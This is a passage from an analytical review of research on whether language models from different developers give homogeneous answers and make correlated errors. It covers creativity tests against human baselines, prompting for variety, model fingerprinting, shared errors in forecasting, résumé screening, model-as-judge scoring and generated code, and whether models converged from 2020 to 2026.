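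That ratio is rough because the original figures come from one model's repeated answers, while the critics drew their pairs from a pool of many models. Jiang and colleagues may also have counted queries rather than pairs. They call the figures shares of "response pairs", but elsewhere they averaged the similarity for each query and counted the queries whose average passed a threshold. If every query averaged 0.81, all of them would pass 0.8, even if nearly half of the individual pairs fell below it.

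For models from rival developers, the stricter baseline of 0.70 to 0.72 is the better comparison. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models. The two ranges cover different numbers of queries, but they suggest that the least similar models' answers were hardly closer than answers expressing two different ideas. DeepSeek-V3 and qwen-max, at 0.82, were clearly above the baseline.

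The stricter baseline may also hide some similarity. The critics measured it on text from language models, so any style the models share would raise it. They found that one model's answers to different prompts were about as alike as different models' answers (0.111 against 0.109), which suggests that a model's own style adds little similarity when the topics differ. All the models could still share a style, or a model's own style could matter only when the topic is the same.

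Quite different sets of answers can also have an average similarity near 0.8. Suppose two answers with the same idea score 0.85 on average and two with different ideas score 0.70. If 80% of the answers use a river and the rest each use something different, both answers use the river in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and the average is 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.70, or about 0.80. A set in which every answer loosely paraphrased the same sentence could have the same average.

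The finding about eight models has a similar problem. The critics calculated that the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models if a model's identity made no difference to what it wrote. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 unrelated writers.

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. They had already acknowledged in their appendix that the contrast between rivers and weavers may oversimplify creative expression, and that text embeddings may not capture its full variety.

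### Why a human baseline matters

Similar answers do not necessarily show a lack of imagination, since most people asked to complete "as busy as a" will say "bee". Models that favour comparing time to a river, a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus, may have lost variety in training, or they may be reproducing what people usually write. Telling these apart requires people's answers to the same prompts, which Jiang and colleagues did not collect. The critics tried to collect some from paid online workers, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

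The best comparison with humans comes from standard creativity tests. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 102 people with seven models, each from a different developer, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. *PNAS Nexus* published a later version in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. In the alternative uses test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In forward flow, they start from one word and repeatedly write the next word that comes to mind. In the divergent association task, they name ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The table gives the average cosine distance between two participants' answers, so a lower number means more similar answers.

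| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Judged one at a time, the models were about as original as people. Wenger and Kenett also scored how far each answer strayed from its prompt, and the models did slightly better than people on two tests and slightly worse on forward flow. Someone who uses one model may therefore get a good idea without realizing that a friend using another company's model got much the same one. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' answers to the divergent association task.

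Format explains part of the gap. Wenger and Kenett embedded everything a participant wrote about an object as one text, and models tended to phrase their uses differently from people. Keeping only one-word uses halved the gap from 0.28 to 0.14, with a distance of 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people. The other two tests fix the format in advance, and people's answers were still more varied than models'.

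Some of the online participants might have used chatbots, which would make people look more alike and understate the gap. To check, Wenger and Kenett compared their participants with people who took the tests in person before chatbots were common. The earlier group's answers varied somewhat more on the alternative uses test and somewhat less on the other two, so the choice of group doesn't change the conclusion.

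In this study, models from different companies differed from each other about as much as versions of Llama did. The average distance on the alternative uses task was 0.445 for the seven models from different developers and 0.441 for five versions of Llama. The test was too small to detect a modest difference, but the result suggests that switching companies may add little more variety than switching between one company's models.

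These models date from 2024. Patel and colleagues, a group that includes Wenger, gave the alternative uses test to models released up to July 2026, and the average distance between different providers' models was below 0.40 among the most recent. Their setup was slightly different and had no new human participants, but their results don't suggest that newer models' answers have become as varied as people's. No comparable human figures exist for ordinary requests like those in Infinity-Chat, so the gap between models and people there could be larger or smaller than on tests that explicitly ask for unusual answers.

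### Asking for more variety

A language model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and the sampling settings control how often it picks unlikely ones. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and found that the answers remained similar. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. The critics replied that no one had shown that min-p increases variety, and that Jiang and colleagues hadn't tried changing the prompt.

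They tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor and measured variety by effective rank. If *λ*ₖ is the share of the variation in the embeddings that lies in direction *k*, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ *λ*ₖ log *λ*ₖ).

Effective rank is 10 if the variation spreads evenly over ten directions, and 1 if it all lies in one. The most effective rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the average effective rank of a single model's answers from 17.4 to 28.9, and that of all the models' answers together from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective rank of the 15 models' average positions rose much less, from 6.5 to 8.1.

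By the language model's labels, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeller could classify, but the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, so some of the measured variety may have come from stranger wording.

Wenger and Kenett also tried changing the instructions. Their strongest appeal for originality, which promised the model $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between models on the alternative uses task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people. Asking for bland, unoriginal answers also raised it, to 0.492, so part of any gain may come from changing the default instructions at all. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still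 proposed similar solutions, most of them digital or technological.

Prompting is therefore an easy way to get more varied text from one model. There is much weaker evidence that it makes rival models produce different ideas from one another, which is the reason to consult more than one.

### Telling the models apart

Models from different companies write differently enough that a classifier can quite reliably tell which one wrote a text. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a fine-tuned embedding model identified which of five chat systems had written a response 97.1% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. A simpler classifier using only single words and word pairs reached 85.5%. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words, and 73.1% when the classifier saw only formatting such as headings and bullet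 points.

The responses can still contain the same ideas. Suppose two models both compare time to a river in 80% of their answers, but one adds a heading to 90% of its answers and the other to 10%. Guessing the model from the heading alone would be right 90% of the time. A classifier can therefore be accurate by using one consistent difference, even if that difference barely changes the cosine, which compares the responses as a whole.

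The formatting and word-order results suggest that much of what distinguishes the models is style, but *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that classifiers could still distinguish GPT, Claude and Gemini after other tools had rewritten or translated the text. A translation replaces every word, so some of the signal must come from which points the models include or how they organise them. The survey also warns that identification is sensitive to the prompt and the sampling settings, so a model may lose its recognisable style when asked to write like somebody else.

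Another approach is to ask questions designed to make models differ. LLMmap identified 42 model versions from eight such questions with more than 95% accuracy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) instead sends a model fixed, harmless prompts and measures how often it returns each possible one-token answer. For example, two models might both usually name the same colour, but one 90% of the time and the other 60%. These results show that models differ measurably, but not that a user would notice.

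Differences in writing may say a little about differences elsewhere, since Tieman and Markou's compression-based distance weakly predicted shared exam errors.

### Opinions and preferences

Much less is known about whether the opinions models give differ by developer. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a comparison of models' legal judgments with people's, argues that models are homogeneous because of how developers build and train them, citing overlapping web data, similar objectives and similar post-training. These causes are plausible, but most of the evidence the paper cites concerns creative or open-ended writing, not judgments, and Jiang and colleagues say their own study can't establish why models repeat one another.

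The older evidence on opinions is mixed. Wenger and Kenett mention a study of ten models from four families that found little sign of shared biases in the models' answers. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to US opinion poll questions with those of the American public. The models over-represented some groups' views, and models with preference training leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier respondents. Using the same annotators could push rival developers' models in the same direction.

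In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and reported that more capable models had more similar preferences. Weaker models choose more erratically, which makes their choices less likely to match, so similarity could rise simply because better models answer more consistently. Accuracy distorts comparisons of exam errors in a similar way.

None of this work tests the leading models of 2026 against each other. Such a test would need to ask each question in several forms, since a model may change its answer when the options are reordered. It would also need to compare the differences between developers with those between successive models from the same developer. If Claude and GPT models disagree no more than two versions of Claude do, the developers' rules have not given their models distinct opinions. The test should leave out questions on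 which nearly all people agree, or analyse them separately, because models would be expected to agree on those too.

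## Shared errors in forecasting, hiring and judging

People who consult several models often combine the results by averaging forecasts, taking a majority vote or asking one model to check another's work. Each method depends on the models making different mistakes. A shared mistake does the same harm whatever caused it, so this section compares the rate of shared errors with the rate expected if the models erred independently, without adjusting for task difficulty.

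### What a group of models is worth

Suppose that *N* models forecast the same things, that each model's errors have variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The error of their average forecast then has variance

*σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*.

If *M* models made independent errors, their average would have an error variance of *σ*²/*M*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent models:

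*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

This number equals *N* if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. It never exceeds 1/*r*, however many models join the group. The table applies the formula to correlations from two 2026 studies.

| Group | *N* | *r* | Effective number | Limit as the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model | 10 | 0.679 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Small models, all different | 10 | 0.396 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
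| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 3 | 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. It assumes the models are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. It also leaves out any bias the models share. If every model overestimates by ten points, their average will also be ten points too high.

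### Forecasts and prediction markets

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model gave one probability per question, based only on the question's title and background description. Spiro defined the error as the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

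The models may have learned some of the answers in training, because the questions had already resolved. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Removing these 154 questions (27%) left 414, on which the average correlation was 0.78, against 0.77 on the full set. Answers that all three models had memorised therefore don't explain the result. But the filter misses answers that only one or two models knew, and it probably removes some questions that were just easy. It also drops confident forecasts only when they came true, so the remaining questions make the models look worse. Spiro recommends repeating the test on questions that are still open.

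A larger problem is that each error includes the randomness of the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each report that probability plus an independent mistake of typically 20 points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecaster's mistake adds 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.29 = 0.86 even though the mistakes are unrelated. Spiro's correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models share false beliefs. Spiro compares them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters, but such correlations depend on how unpredictable the questions are. People's errors on the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison.

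Averaging the three forecasts does not remove that unpredictability, so the effective number remains useful. Spiro puts it at about 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models at a correlation of 0.77. Three models at that correlation are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones.

The average of the three models' forecasts would still have been slightly better than any one model's. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared error, so lower is better. Claude scored 0.161, Gemini 0.182 and GPT-4o 0.183. Together with the correlations and each model's average bias, these scores imply about 0.150 for the average of the three, 7% lower than Claude's score. The Metaculus community scored 0.084, although its members could follow the news and revise their forecasts. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, and combining their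 forecasts does not remove that bias.

The models may have learned some of their biases from people. On questions from before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' average biases in five subject areas correlated with the models' at 0.87, and both groups' forecasts on technology questions were about 25 points too high. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only five areas, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of later questions.

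The other correlations in the table come from Begin and colleagues, whose prediction-market study also tested whether adding copies of a model helps. In their market, copies of a small Llama model traded shares in the two possible answers to a question. If the agents had bought *q*₁ shares of one answer and *q*₂ of the other, the first answer's price was

exp(*q*₁/100) / (exp(*q*₁/100) + exp(*q*₂/100)).

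An agent bought shares in its preferred answer only if its stated confidence was higher than the price, and each purchase raised the price for the next agent. Ten copies reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, a difference within the margin of error. With 5 to 40 copies, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% and the effective number between 1.41 and 1.48, close to the limit in the table.

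Groups of different models did better on this measure, but the 2.2 in the table assumes ten different models, and the study had four. Begin and colleagues estimated an effective number of about 2.3 for a mixture of Llama and Qwen agents, which looks too high. In a group with five of each, 20 of the 45 pairs are copies of the same model, and the correlations they report give an effective number of about 1.9. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised their effective number from 1.57 to 2.05, with no clear change in accuracy. All these markets used questions about common misconceptions, which have known answers, so the results may not apply to markets on future events.

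### Screening job applicants

Kim and colleagues had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and measured each model's error by subtracting their rating from the model's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, which could easily be chance, and it was higher for more accurate models. As with the forecasts, subtracting the same number from both models' ratings pushes the correlation up, because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, both models will seem too generous.

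Their hiring simulation avoids this problem because it uses only the models' rankings. Every firm ranks the applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, they would all reject a given applicant about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). When the firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none. The 20 firms therefore left about as many applicants without an interview as five or six independent firms would have.

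The 0.3% baseline is too strict a standard of fairness. Competent recruiters filling the same job should agree that some applicants are unsuitable, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but their exclusion rate doesn't account for how well the rejected applicants fitted the job. It also doesn't account for the further offers firms make after the interviews when their first choice goes elsewhere.

They also simulated this with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one post. Applicants ranked the firms at random. The simulation found a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their own matches. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found jobs got firms they ranked higher, because the firms agreed about whom they wanted and the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

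In the simulated markets that used models, firms did worst when they all relied on the same one, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best when each used a recent model from one of the five companies. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

The shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely to be hired, because 30 firms with the same ranking offer few additional chances.

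### Models as judges

Developers and researchers often use one model to score another's answers, and shared errors distort these scores in a predictable way. In the simplest case, the judge marks an answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. The difference between the judged accuracy and the true accuracy is then

The difference is the share of questions on which the judge and the other model choose the same wrong answer, minus the share on which the other model is right and the judge is wrong.

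Suppose a judge model that accepts answers matching its own is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the model it is judging is right on 60. If both are right on 55 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 9, the judge will accept 64 answers, four too many. The judge tends to underrate a model more accurate than itself. If that model is right on 90 questions, including 78 of the judge's 80, and shares 5 wrong answers with the judge, it will score 83, seven too few. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

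Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge. Qwen2.5 72B accepted as correct 71% of the written answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple choice and the Llama model 51%.

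Judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a more accurate model deserves a higher score and also tends to have more in common with a capable judge. The partial correlation, which removes the part of both score and similarity that accuracy predicts, ranged from 0.35 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to 0.65 for three of the judges, including Llama 3.1 8B. Similarity therefore accounted for between 12% and 42% of the variation in judges' scores that accuracy did not explain.

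The adjustment is imperfect because it uses accuracy on the multiple-choice versions. If the models most similar to a judge also wrote better answers than their multiple-choice results suggested, the judge would have been right to score them higher. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation, which would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

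The bias Kim and colleagues found also applied to models from other families, so leaving the judge out of a leaderboard's ranking doesn't remove it. They recommend using questions with known answers to calibrate each pairing of judge and model separately.

### Facts about writing systems

Models from different companies can also agree on false answers in an obscure subject. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write the script from right to left. Each model was right on 74.5% to 81.5% of the 3,000 questions, and all four were wrong on 172. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about five.

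Many of the 172 unanimous errors are doubtful, however. In 75 of them, the models classified a script as used for religion and Fukui's database did not. The database codes the traditional Mongolian script as not religious, presumably because its main uses were secular, but Mongolian Buddhists have also printed scriptures in it. Fukui acknowledges that this feature is disputable and repeated the analysis without it, which left 97 unanimous errors. Some of those also look doubtful. For example, answering that demotic, a late Egyptian script, was written from right to left counts as an error, although that was its normal direction.

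The remaining errors are still many more than would be expected if the models erred independently, and most can't be traced to a single feature. In 62 of the 97, the models attributed a feature to a script that, according to the database, lacks it. The four models differed more in their accuracy on individual scripts, which correlated at only 0.37 to 0.58, than in their tendencies to over- or under-attribute each of the ten features, which correlated at 0.85 or more. Fukui attributes the shared tendencies to the text that all four models were trained on, which describes many minority scripts mainly from outsiders' perspectives. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

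### Shared bugs in code

Like language models, programs written separately by people can share errors, which has worried software engineers for decades. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programmers and found that their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

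Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents, systems that let a model write and test software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the original specification, which was for part of an imaginary missile-defence system. Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently.

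Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the specified conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this bug would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8.

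The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. OpenAI's Codex was the exception, with no failures in its 11 accepted programs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the 387. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, because two or more of its members made the same mistakes.

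*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding solutions that failed basic tests, the researchers formed groups of three or five programs and compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the possible gain. Groups from a single model achieved only 24%. Varying the language or the prompt made much less difference than varying the model.

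Shared failures were more pronounced on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The researchers measured how far the overlap between two programs' failures exceeded chance, in standard deviations, and the average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that increase arises because there were more edge cases than ordinary tests. Two programs that fail on exactly the same tests get the maximum score, √(*T* − 1) on *T* tests, which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the average of 20.6 edge cases. As a share of the maximum, the overlap rose only from about 68% to 77%. The baseline also treats all tests in a group as equally hard, so differences in difficulty probably explain some of the overlap.

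The stronger models in this study had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped least, at 0.80, while the older Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice exams. A program can fail in many more ways than an exam answer, which may leave capable models more room to differ, but nobody has compared the same models on both kinds of task.

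### When a second developer's model helps

A less correlated model improves an average only if it is also accurate enough. Suppose the better of two models has a typical error of 1 and the other has a typical error of *v*, with neither biased in one direction. The variance of their average is (1 + *v*² + 2*rv*)/4, so averaging beats the better model only if

*v*² + 2*rv* < 3.

If two models' errors are independent, an equal-weight average of their forecasts beats the better model as long as the weaker model's typical error is less than 73% larger. If their errors have a correlation of 0.78, the limit falls to about 12%. This is one reason why a vote among 15 models on Colombian law did worse than the best of them.

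The coding results show the same trade-off. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, mixed groups of five achieved a larger share of the possible gain than groups from one model, but their programs completely solved 91% of problems, against 94% for the single-model groups. This is probably because the strongest models produced more of the solutions that passed the basic tests, so they dominated the single-model groups. Mixing models is most useful when several are about equally good.

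Differences can also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller model's answers and can end up outperforming it. They tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The larger models started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, and the smaller models, which had already trained on the tasks, were 4.1 points better. Training on the smaller models' answers raised the larger models' accuracy by 7.4 points.

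A larger model trained on a smaller model's answers improved more when the two made less similar mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of that reflected the gap in accuracy between the models, and the correlation was −0.35 after controlling for it. The smaller model answered some test questions correctly that the larger one got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers instead, the larger model got 42% of these questions right.

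## Whether leading models grew more alike from 2020 to 2026

No published study appears to have directly tested whether leading models grew more alike from 2020 to 2026. Such a study would need to give the same questions to each year's leading models, one or two per developer, and judge their shared errors against one baseline. Researchers have compared models' free text by release date, but only from 2023 onwards, and the large studies of wrong answers sort models by accuracy, not release date.

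Kim and colleagues' public HELM data include GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 2023, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. Anyone could compare the two trios on the same 14,042 questions. Two dates are too few to show a trend, but this comparison would be a better start than sorting models by accuracy.

### How many developers were near the frontier

The question hardly applies to 2020, because GPT-3 had no close rival. It had about ten times as many parameters as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, the largest earlier model to use all its parameters on every token.

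The table gives a rough count for three years. The 2023 count uses the MMLU scores listed by Kim and colleagues, in which GPT-4 scored above 80% and the next group scored in the seventies. The 2026 grouping is a judgment, and a different test or cut-off would move some models to a different group.

| Year | Level with the best | Some way behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI | Microsoft and Google, with models under a tenth of the size |
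| 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, 01.AI |
| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | At least Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI, Xiaomi and Z.ai |

There are fewer independent lineages, meaning models that don't descend from or learn from one another, than developers. Writer's Palmyra X v3 scored 78% on HELM, which would put it in the second group for 2023, but its wrong answers were almost identical to those of Google's Text Unicorn. For 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic has accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on their models' outputs. All three pretrain their own base models, so their models would be only partly dependent even if the accusations are true. A cautious count for 2026 is six to nine lineages, compared with one in 2020.

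New entrants also change the average similarity, even when the existing models stay the same. Suppose three leading models have a similarity score of 0.20 with each other, and a fourth arrives that scores 0.50 with one of them and 0.20 with the other two. The average over all pairs rises from 0.20 to 0.25. A fair series would therefore report the average for a fixed set of developers over time as well as for the whole group.

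### Accuracy as a stand-in for date

Both large error studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues took this to mean that newer models may be converging. That inference works only if more accurate models are newer, which is not always true. On HELM, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored at least 80%, while Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, scored under 60%.

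The problem is at least as serious in Goel and colleagues' five accuracy bands. Their 130 models range from Google's Flan-T5 of 2022 to models from December 2024, and many belong to families released in several sizes at about the same time. Llama 3.2 1B came out two months after Llama 3.1 70B but almost certainly belongs in a much lower band. The bands therefore reflect size as well as age. Neither study includes GPT-3 or any model from 2025 or 2026.

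Kim and colleagues' résumé experiment included a small test of recency. Their regression marked the most recent model from each of five companies and controlled for accuracy, measured by how well each model's ratings matched a person's. Being the latest model added 0.016 to the correlation between two models' errors for one model in the pair and 0.005 for the other, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The experiment had only 20 models, and all five of the latest ones came out in 2024, so it provides little evidence about change over several years.

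Sorting the models by date would not be enough to show whether they grew more alike, because few tests suit the models of every year. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic's Claude 2 of July 2023 scored 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025 scored 87%. Two models with independent errors would both miss about 84 questions at Claude 2's level, but only about three at Grok 4's level, which is too few to measure how often they choose the same wrong option.

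Moving to a harder test solves that problem but changes the questions, including the tempting wrong answers that produce much of the agreement. A good series would need some models to take both the old and the new test.

### How faulty questions can create a trend

Wrong answer keys inflate measured agreement more as genuine errors become rarer, and this alone can create a trend. Suppose both models in a pair "miss" three defective questions and give the same answer to such questions 90% of the time. They also share *g* genuine errors, on which they choose the same wrong option 40% of the time. The measured rate of agreement when both are wrong is then

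(0.9 × 3 + 0.4*g*) / (3 + *g*).

| Genuine shared errors | Measured agreement |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.70 |

Agreement rises from 0.47 to 0.70 only because the models make fewer genuine mistakes. When they do make them, they are exactly as likely as before to make the same one. A plot of this score by release date would therefore appear to show convergence.

Faulty questions are common enough to affect these comparisons. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam. The scores of six leading models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the revised questions, and by roughly 7 to 11 points over the full set. Some of the gain may come from clearer wording rather than corrected answers. But if corrected answers account for much of it, earlier comparisons on this exam counted many shared correct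 answers as shared errors.

Mistakes in answer keys should account for only a small share of the errors that weak models have in common, because weak models make many genuine errors, and some evidence supports this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimation (rough numerical estimates from general knowledge). An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible mistakes. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty answers were not the main source of the errors the models shared.

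Genuine errors can produce a similar trend, because models probably stop making some kinds sooner than others. Suppose two models both miss 100 questions through ignorance and another 20 through a common misconception. They give the same wrong answer to a third of the first group and 80% of the second, so they agree on 49 of the 120 questions, or 41%. If better training teaches both models the answers to 90 questions in the first group but doesn't correct the misconceptions, they agree on 19 of the 30 questions they still miss, or 64%.

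Unlike the agreement on faulty questions, this agreement is real, and it would matter to someone looking for the models' common blind spots. But although agreement when both models are wrong has risen by half, the number of questions on which they give the same wrong answer has fallen from 49 to 19, so someone who uses one model to check another is now better off. Any claim about a trend should therefore include the number of shared wrong answers as well as the rate.

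### What dated samples of writing show

Comparing open-ended answers avoids the problem of faulty answer keys. The longest series is from Patel and colleagues, who collected answers from 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the 27 months with a release into nine periods of three such months each, and compared only models from different companies within the same period. The periods cover unequal lengths of time because releases were rarer at first.

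Patel and colleagues found that the average cosine distance between rival models' answers fell in both of their tests. It fell from about 0.50 to under 0.40 on the alternative uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on 100 ordinary requests from the Infinity-Chat dataset. To check that no single company drove the result, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with a randomly chosen model representing each family in each period, and the trend was downward every time.

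That makes the direction fairly certain for these prompts and this measure of distance. But resampling doesn't test whether other prompts would give the same result, the alternative uses test had only ten objects, and each model answered each prompt only once. The larger fall comes from the test that embedded a model's whole list of uses as one text. On that test, Wenger and Kenett found that shared phrasing accounted for about half the gap between models and people. If chatbots now format lists in similar ways, some of the fall would reflect formatting.

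Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured meaning and form separately. They chose one model per year for 2024, 2025 and 2026 from each of five families: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Z.ai's GLM and IBM's Granite. Each model answered 279 open-ended prompts at least 30 times. The researchers scored the answers on 25 measures, including the meaning of individual sentences, overlap in wording, range of vocabulary, use of headings and lists, and how answers open and close.

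Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between different models' answers changed significantly on 21 of the measures and increased on 14 of those, so the models mostly became less alike. The distance between repeated answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17, so models' own answers mostly became more repetitive.

Qiu and colleagues' findings contradict those of Patel and colleagues less than they seem to, because both found that whole-answer embeddings converged. The differences that grew were in finer detail of content, in wording, and in habits such as how an answer begins. The disagreement is therefore about how much weight embeddings deserve. Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. The embedding score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, compared with 0.61 for a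 method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. The embedding score had no significant correlation with the ratings for form.

A simple count of measures is also a rough guide, because some measures overlap, such as whether an answer uses lists and how densely it uses them, and a change in the use of headings counts as much as a change in content. The five families are also open-weight models that Qiu and colleagues chose partly for their comparable sizes, so they are not the leading models of their years. For someone who consults several chatbots to get different ideas, the divergence in sentence-level content is the most relevant finding, and the convergence in overall meaning probably matters more than the divergence in openings and vocabulary.

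The evidence from single-word answers is mixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared such answers from 105 models and found that, within six companies' successive releases, later models tended to give more conventional answers. The evidence for this trend was marginal (*p* = 0.042), and Claude and DeepSeek models were exceptions. Claude models also helped run the study and analyse the data, according to its note on AI use, and some Claude models were among its subjects.

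*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* tested how models choose the important sentences in a text and found that agreement between models rose over about two years. The paper calls this trend only suggestive because the newer models also differed in size and in whether their weights were open. A follow-up test of four more models, which one company had released within a few months, found no trend with release date, though a few months may be too short to show one.

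Some convergence comes from models getting more answers right. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used older and newer models from OpenAI and Google to score the same texts. For one score, a "specificity ratio" that a counting rule can also calculate, agreement between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 for the older models to 0.61 for the newer ones. Both companies' models also moved closer to the counting rule, with Google's going from 0.44 to 0.65, so at least part of the increased agreement came from more accurate counting.

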